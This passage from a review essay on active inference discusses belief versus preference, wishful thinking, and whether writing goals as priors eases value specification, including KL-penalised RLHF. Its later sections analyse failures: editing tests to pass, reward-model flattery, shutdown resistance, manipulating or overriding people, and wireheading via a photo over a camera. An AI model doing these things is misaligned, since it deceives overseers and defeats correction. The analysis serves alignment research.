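The preference version keeps the preference distribution separate from the predictive distribution, and David Hyland's reply to the objection relies on this separation. Junker and colleagues add that experience has to change only the predictions, so an agent that prefers red but lives where everything is blue can learn to expect blue and still prefer red. Byrnes's and Klein's objections therefore apply to the optimistic version but not to the preference version. An agent with separate preferences can learn that this water causes illness without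 losing its preference for being hydrated.

The separation between belief and preference is less complete for the agent's own actions. The probability it gives to a policy is both a forecast of what it will do and the rule it uses to choose. Sun and Firestone's drinker can expect that going to the bar will end badly, but unless the model has some further term, that forecast should also make the drinker less likely to go.

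Yon and colleagues point to real cases of this kind. People with an addiction may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel driven to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions that they believe have no effect. A habit term might account for some of these cases, as it did for the simulated rat that went on collecting a reward it no longer preferred, but then the habit explains the behaviour rather than the preference distribution.

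### Wishful thinking

Byrnes has also objected that mixing desires with beliefs invites wishful thinking. The heater example shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent has no idea whether the heater is on, so its prior probability that it is on should be 0.5. Cold air should lower that to 0.11. If the prior also encodes a preference for heat, it may be 0.9, and cold air then lowers it only to 0.53. If the agent's only control is a button that toggles the heater, it leaves the button alone because it believes the heater is probably on, and it stays cold.

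An agent with separate distributions keeps its belief at 0.11 and its preference for warm air at 0.9. It predicts warm air with probability 0.82 if it presses the button and 0.28 if it doesn't, so it presses. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who accepts that adaptive action in the optimistic version requires "systematic misrepresentations of the environment".

Using separate distributions does not by itself prevent wishful thinking, because the agent may combine them badly. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* describes a naive method in which the agent draws a goal at random from its desired distribution and then infers which action would lead there. This method accounts for how desirable the goal is but not for whether the agent can reach it.

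For example, an agent might choose between a guaranteed small prize and a ticket that wins a grand prize one time in a thousand and otherwise wins nothing. Its preferences are 0.89 for the grand prize, 0.10 for the small one and 0.01 for nothing. Since only the ticket can lead to the grand prize or to nothing, an agent using the naive method buys it with probability 0.90. Minimizing expected free energy avoids this mistake, because the ticket has a risk of 4.59 and the small prize has a risk of 2.30.

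### Learning to predict and learning to act

Byrnes's other objection is that failed forecasts and failed actions provide different information for learning. The observation that contradicts a forecast also shows what the forecast should have been, so forecasting suits supervised learning, in which the learner sees the right answer after each attempt. A failed action doesn't reveal which action would have worked better, so learning to act calls for reinforcement learning. Byrnes concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for changing its predictions and changing the world, even if one equation describes both.

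Leventov agrees that most systems implement the two separately, but he thinks it is still useful to study them together, because they work together in one brain and an animal perceives in order to act. This view is compatible with nearly everything Byrnes says about the mechanism.

The objection is strongest against the claim that perception and action are a single process. In the mountain car simulation, perception and action shared one objective, but the agent had already learned the successful movement by watching. The preference version has a separate calculation for policies. Its agents also avoid part of the problem because they learn by prediction where actions lead, then compute which action to take. This works in small grids, but in larger problems designers may train a neural network to choose actions directly, and then the lack of a right answer matters again.

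### What "belief" means in the theory

Leventov's main defence is that "belief" in active inference is a purely technical term for a probability distribution. When a reader asked why not simply describe a goal with a utility function, Leventov replied that real agents' goals are almost never sharp, so describing them still requires a distribution. But utilities can be graded too, and a softmax would turn them into the same distribution.

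Junker and colleagues agree about the word. A distribution gets its direction of fit only from its role in the decision-making system. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, respond to the worry that the theory's mathematics has no term for desire by separating models of movement, which need no desires, from models of decisions, which have terms that act as desires. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, still argues that the dichotomy is unnecessary and defines desire as a chain of inferences that ends in the precision of policies.

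On this reading, calling a fixed preference distribution a belief adds nothing to the account of what the agent does. That changes if the agent learns its preferences from experience. In a further experiment on the frozen lake, Sajid and colleagues started agents with no preferences and let them count the outcomes they met, so that familiar outcomes became preferred ones. Some agents kept finding the frisbee and came to seek it. Others kept falling into the hole, and agents that were also allowed to learn about the lake explored at first, then went straight to the hole after five trials. Here the preference is a belief, because it is an estimate of the agent's usual behaviour that the agent revises in light of evidence. Sajid and colleagues count such an agent as successful because its behaviour is consistent over time, though they acknowledge that a designer might disagree.

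## Does writing goals as priors make an AI's values easier to specify?

Value specification is the problem of stating an AI system's goals so that pursuing them produces what people intended. A designer who rewards a cleaning robot for each piece of litter it collects may get a robot that tips out the bin and collects the litter again. Turning that reward into a preference distribution keeps the mistake, because the robot then assigns high probability to collecting a lot of litter. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, call the choice of prior preferences "the same question as how to design the rewards".

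Any advantage must therefore come from something other than the notation. For example, a distribution might be easier to learn from people's behaviour, or an agent that matches a distribution might behave less extremely than one that maximises a number.

### Copying people, then shifting the outcomes

The most explicit proposal comes from a reader's online reply to Byrnes's criticism of the free energy principle. The reader worried that an agent with the goal of ending world hunger might decide to kill everyone.

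Designers would first watch people make decisions in some area and estimate the joint distribution of their actions and the outcomes. The decisions need only be acceptable, not optimal. The designers would train an agent to reproduce that distribution, using the divergence between predicted and desired futures that Millidge and colleagues proposed as an alternative to expected free energy (G). This agent should behave like an average person in the same job. The designers would then train a second agent on a target with better outcomes but the same distribution of actions. Keeping that distribution the same should rule out drastic measures.

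Suppose ambulance dispatchers send 30 of every 100 patients to a specialist hospital and 70 to the nearest one. Thirty patients are seriously ill, but the dispatchers recognise only 15 of them and send 15 mild cases to the specialists instead of the rest. Mild cases always recover. Serious cases recover 90% of the time with specialists and 50% of the time elsewhere, so 91 patients recover. An agent that sends all 30 serious cases to the specialists raises this to 97 while keeping the same 30/70 split between hospitals.

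No agent that keeps to these rates can reach 99. The reader accepted that some outcome distributions can't be achieved, and suggested shifting the target slightly and retraining to find feasible ones.

Fixing the rates is a limited safeguard because it doesn't determine when the agent takes each action. If dispatchers hang up on the 1% of callers who are pranksters, an agent could match that rate by hanging up on a different 1%. To prevent this, the target would have to describe which actions people take in which circumstances, which requires far more data.

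Byrnes liked the aim but doubted that anyone could obtain the distribution. Many human actions are invisible, such as recalling a memory or deciding what to think about. Even a visible movement may be deliberate or caused by a gust of wind. The outcomes that matter most for an advanced AI, such as new inventions, have never happened, so they don't appear in any record of human behaviour. He also argued that an AI needs trial-and-error exploration to understand the world better than people do.

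The reader conceded that the two formalisms are equally expressive, and thought that designers who know the reward should use reinforcement learning. The reader saw the distribution as useful when designers can observe behaviour but don't know the goals or beliefs behind it. If that is right, the safety of the proposal comes from the human data, and designers could use the same data to restrict a reward maximiser.

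### Learning preferences from experts

Shin and colleagues tested a simpler way to learn preferences. Many active inference studies use a bell curve around the final goal as the preference distribution at every time step. In the mountain car task, this penalises the car for backing up the opposite slope, which it must do to reach the goal. Shin and colleagues instead trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from expert runs to predict what an expert would observe next. They then used the log probability of an observation under this network, plus an epistemic term, as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. In effect, the network supplies the intermediate goals that Torresan and colleagues set by hand.

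They tested this on three standard control tasks, averaging results over 50 runs. The learned preference helped most on the mountain car task, where agents with the fixed goal learned little. On that task and a pole-balancing task, the method also beat an older algorithm that infers a reward function from expert behaviour. But behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did about as well on the mountain car and better at balancing the pole. The epistemic term made no significant difference.

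The method partly answers Byrnes, because the network learns the preference from observations alone, without anyone identifying the expert's actions. It doesn't help with unprecedented outcomes, because the network has no sound basis for scoring situations no expert has encountered. The results show that designers can learn a preference distribution from people, but they don't show that this works better than learning a reward or copying actions.

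### Target distributions in language models

Language models are a much larger example. Developers first train a model to predict human text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, and adjust the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model which only maximises reward should end up producing nothing but the highest-scoring text. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

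J = E[r(x)] − β KL[π ‖ π₀]

Here x is a text, r(x) is its reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Maximising J is the same as minimising KL[π ‖ π*]. This has the form of risk in active inference, with the model's output as the predictive distribution and π* as the preference distribution. They make the connection themselves, naming active inference as a more general framework of this kind. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of states.

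Suppose the original model can give three replies, and the reward model wrongly scores flattery highest.

| Reply | Original probability | Reward | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | below 0.001 |
| Helpful | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Flattering | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | above 0.999 |

The model flatters about a third of the time under a heavy penalty and almost all the time under a light one. The prior limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't correct the reward itself. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want. In two studies they cite, annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

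For value specification, the main benefit of writing goals as priors is that it separates choosing a target from reaching it. A designer who wants a model never to swear can give every text with a swear word a probability of zero and scale up the probabilities of all other texts by the same factor. If the trained model still swears, training has failed to reach that target, but if it is polite and useless, the designer chose the wrong target.

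Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the penalised method works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that maximising reward without the penalty degrades the model, while a method that matches a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results.

Later work on the penalty reports more mixed results. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. It also cites a finding that, at a given distance from the original model, the penalty raises the reward model's score without improving the true reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity if the original model is reasonably capable, but lowers training accuracy somewhat.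 According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. The table also shows the need for tuning, since a tenfold change in β turns a varied target into a nearly certain one.

The direction of the divergence matters too. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that methods which minimise the divergence of the model from the target, as Korbak and colleagues describe, remain prone to settling on a single solution. Risk in active inference is a divergence in the same direction.

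A target can also move during training. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, reinforcement learning in effect pushes a model towards its current distribution over right answers. Suppose two right answers each have a probability of 0.5, which gives an entropy of 0.693. A noisy update then moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, and is equally likely to favour either answer. Neither answer gains on average, but the entropy falls to 0.673 in both cases, and the next update starts from the new probabilities.

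Huang and colleagues prove that when a model trains on its own samples in a simplified process, entropy falls on average under certain conditions. They think the same effect partly explains the loss of variety in reinforcement learning, and they propose a penalty to preserve the distribution over correct answers. A distribution is therefore a stable way to specify a goal only if something keeps it from changing.

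### Can an agent doubt its own goal?

Another claimed advantage concerns agents that may have the wrong goal. De Vries (2026) argues in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that a standard reinforcement learning agent has "no principled mechanism for resolving its own uncertainty" about whether its reward function is correct, because the reward is not part of its inference.

This is true of an agent with a fixed reward function, but a designer can instead make the agent infer the reward. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Serving the right drink earns a reward of 1, serving the wrong one earns 0, and asking first reduces the reward by 0.1. Guessing has an expected reward of 0.5 and asking 0.9, so a reward maximiser asks. An active inference agent with a fixed preference of 0.99 for serving coffee isn't uncertain about its goal, so it doesn't ask.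 Whether the agent asks depends on whether it treats its goal as uncertain, and a designer can arrange that in either framework.

De Vries also lists having no separate reward-design layer as an advantage, though someone still has to specify the preference model. De Vries makes no benchmark comparisons and says the engineering case for active inference is largely unvalidated.

### Laws, words and other people's models

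In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) give a simulated self-driving car preferences that depend on the legal context. The car may change lanes across a dashed line but not a full one, except that it should cross even a full line to make way when there is a siren. It mildly prefers to end up in the right-hand lane in normal traffic and strongly prefers it in an emergency. It also prefers not to hear other drivers honk, which they do whenever it wrongly crosses a full line.

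The researchers ran seven combinations of lines and sirens, with ten decisions in each. With a full line and no emergency, the car stayed in its lane. In an emergency, it crossed the full line despite the honking. With no siren and a full line that became dashed, the car waited and then crossed. The researchers set the preferences by hand to illustrate the idea, and the car doesn't learn from experience.

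A reward function can depend on context in the same way. If reaching the right-hand lane has a reward of 1 in normal traffic and 5 in an emergency, and honking has a reward of −3, then crossing a full line, which leads to both, has a total reward of −2 in normal traffic and 2 in an emergency.

The simulation also has a specification problem. The car prefers to avoid the honking that follows when it breaks the law, but it has no preference about obeying the law itself. On an empty road, a car with an accurate model would expect no honking and presumably cross the full line.

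In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) proposes writing preferences in ordinary language for agents built from language models. Human values would sit at the top of a hierarchy of such agents, and people could read each agent's goals directly. Wen argues that minimising surprise makes an agent less likely to exploit a badly specified goal and more responsive to correction.

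But an agent that strongly expects to finish its task would find a shutdown surprising, and so would have a reason to prevent it. Writing preferences in plain language doesn't remove the loopholes either. One of Wen's sample preferences includes "satisfying all test cases", which an agent could achieve by editing the tests. Wen reports no experiments and describes the predictions as hypothetical.

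A more ambitious idea is to have the AI work out what people want. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) suggest that an AI should infer people's models of the world, which in active inference contain their preferences. They define a person's well-being as the log probability of that person's experience under the person's own model, and harm as the negative of this, which is surprisal. As an illustration, they sketch Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or allow one to come to harm, as a preference distribution in which greater harm is exponentially less probable.

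This definition causes a problem when people expect something they don't want. Suppose a patient with chronic pain expects to be in pain tomorrow with probability 0.9. If the AI treats this forecast as a preference, it counts a day of pain as 0.11 units of harm and a day of relief as 2.30. To avoid this, the AI would have to separate the patient's forecasts from their wishes, but the paper relies on the principle that "expectations are preferences".

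Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties with their proposal. An AI could conform to people's expectations without helping them, as a rock at rest does. An AI that understands people well could manipulate them, and one that serves their well-being might override their orders. The researchers recommend limiting such an AI's power to intervene until it is better than people at understanding what benefits them. The scheme also requires agents that can learn the structure of other agents' models, which nobody has built.

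Some researchers expect active inference agents to be cautious, because the risk term heavily penalises outcomes that have a low probability under the preference distribution. This caution protects people only from outcomes that the designer or the learning process has given a low probability in that distribution.

### A photograph over the camera

An agent can also satisfy a preference about what it observes by interfering with its senses. Filan asked Kulveit why an agent that predicts seeing its hand around a cup should pick up the cup, rather than look at a picture of a hand holding one. Kulveit replied that such pictures are rare and that a static one probably wouldn't fit the agent's model of the world.

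More convincing illusions do fool people. In the rubber hand experiments, someone touches a visible rubber hand and the subject's hidden real hand at the same time. Subjects begin to treat the rubber hand as their own and react when someone attacks it with a knife. Kulveit suspects that people would fall into "wireheading traps", where they produce the signal of success without actually succeeding, more often if convincing illusions were easy to make.

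A robot may be able to create a convincing illusion very easily. Suppose a robot in a dirty room has a reliable camera and prefers to observe "clean" with probability 0.99. Cleaning works 90% of the time, so its risk is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) = 0.144. If the robot tapes a photo of a clean room over the camera, it is certain to observe "clean", and the risk is −ln 0.99 = 0.010. Ambiguity is zero in both cases, so G equals the risk.

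| What the preferences are about | G for cleaning | G for the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Camera readings | 0.144 | 0.010 |
| The state of the room | 0.144 | 4.605 |

With preferences over camera readings, the photo gets the better (lower) score, and its advantage grows if the camera is worse. If the camera misreads the room 10% of the time, the photo still scores 0.010, but the score for cleaning rises to 0.691 because "clean" readings become less likely and every reading becomes harder to predict.

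When preferences are over the state of the room, the photo scores −ln 0.01 = 4.605 because the robot predicts that the room will stay dirty behind it. De Vries defines preferences over states in this way. But a designer can move a reward from readings to states just as easily. Giving a reward of 1 for a "clean" reading makes the photo worth 1 and cleaning worth 0.9, while giving it for a clean room reduces the photo's worth to 0 and leaves cleaning at 0.9.

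In either framework, the robot then needs accurate beliefs about the room, which wishful thinking could undermine. The designer also has to find the part of the robot's model that represents a clean room. This is easy in a small model that the designer wrote. But if the robot learns its own model, a variable may have matched the state of the room throughout training only because nobody covered the camera. If that variable actually tracks the camera reading, a preference of 0.99 for its "clean" value makes the photo the better option again.
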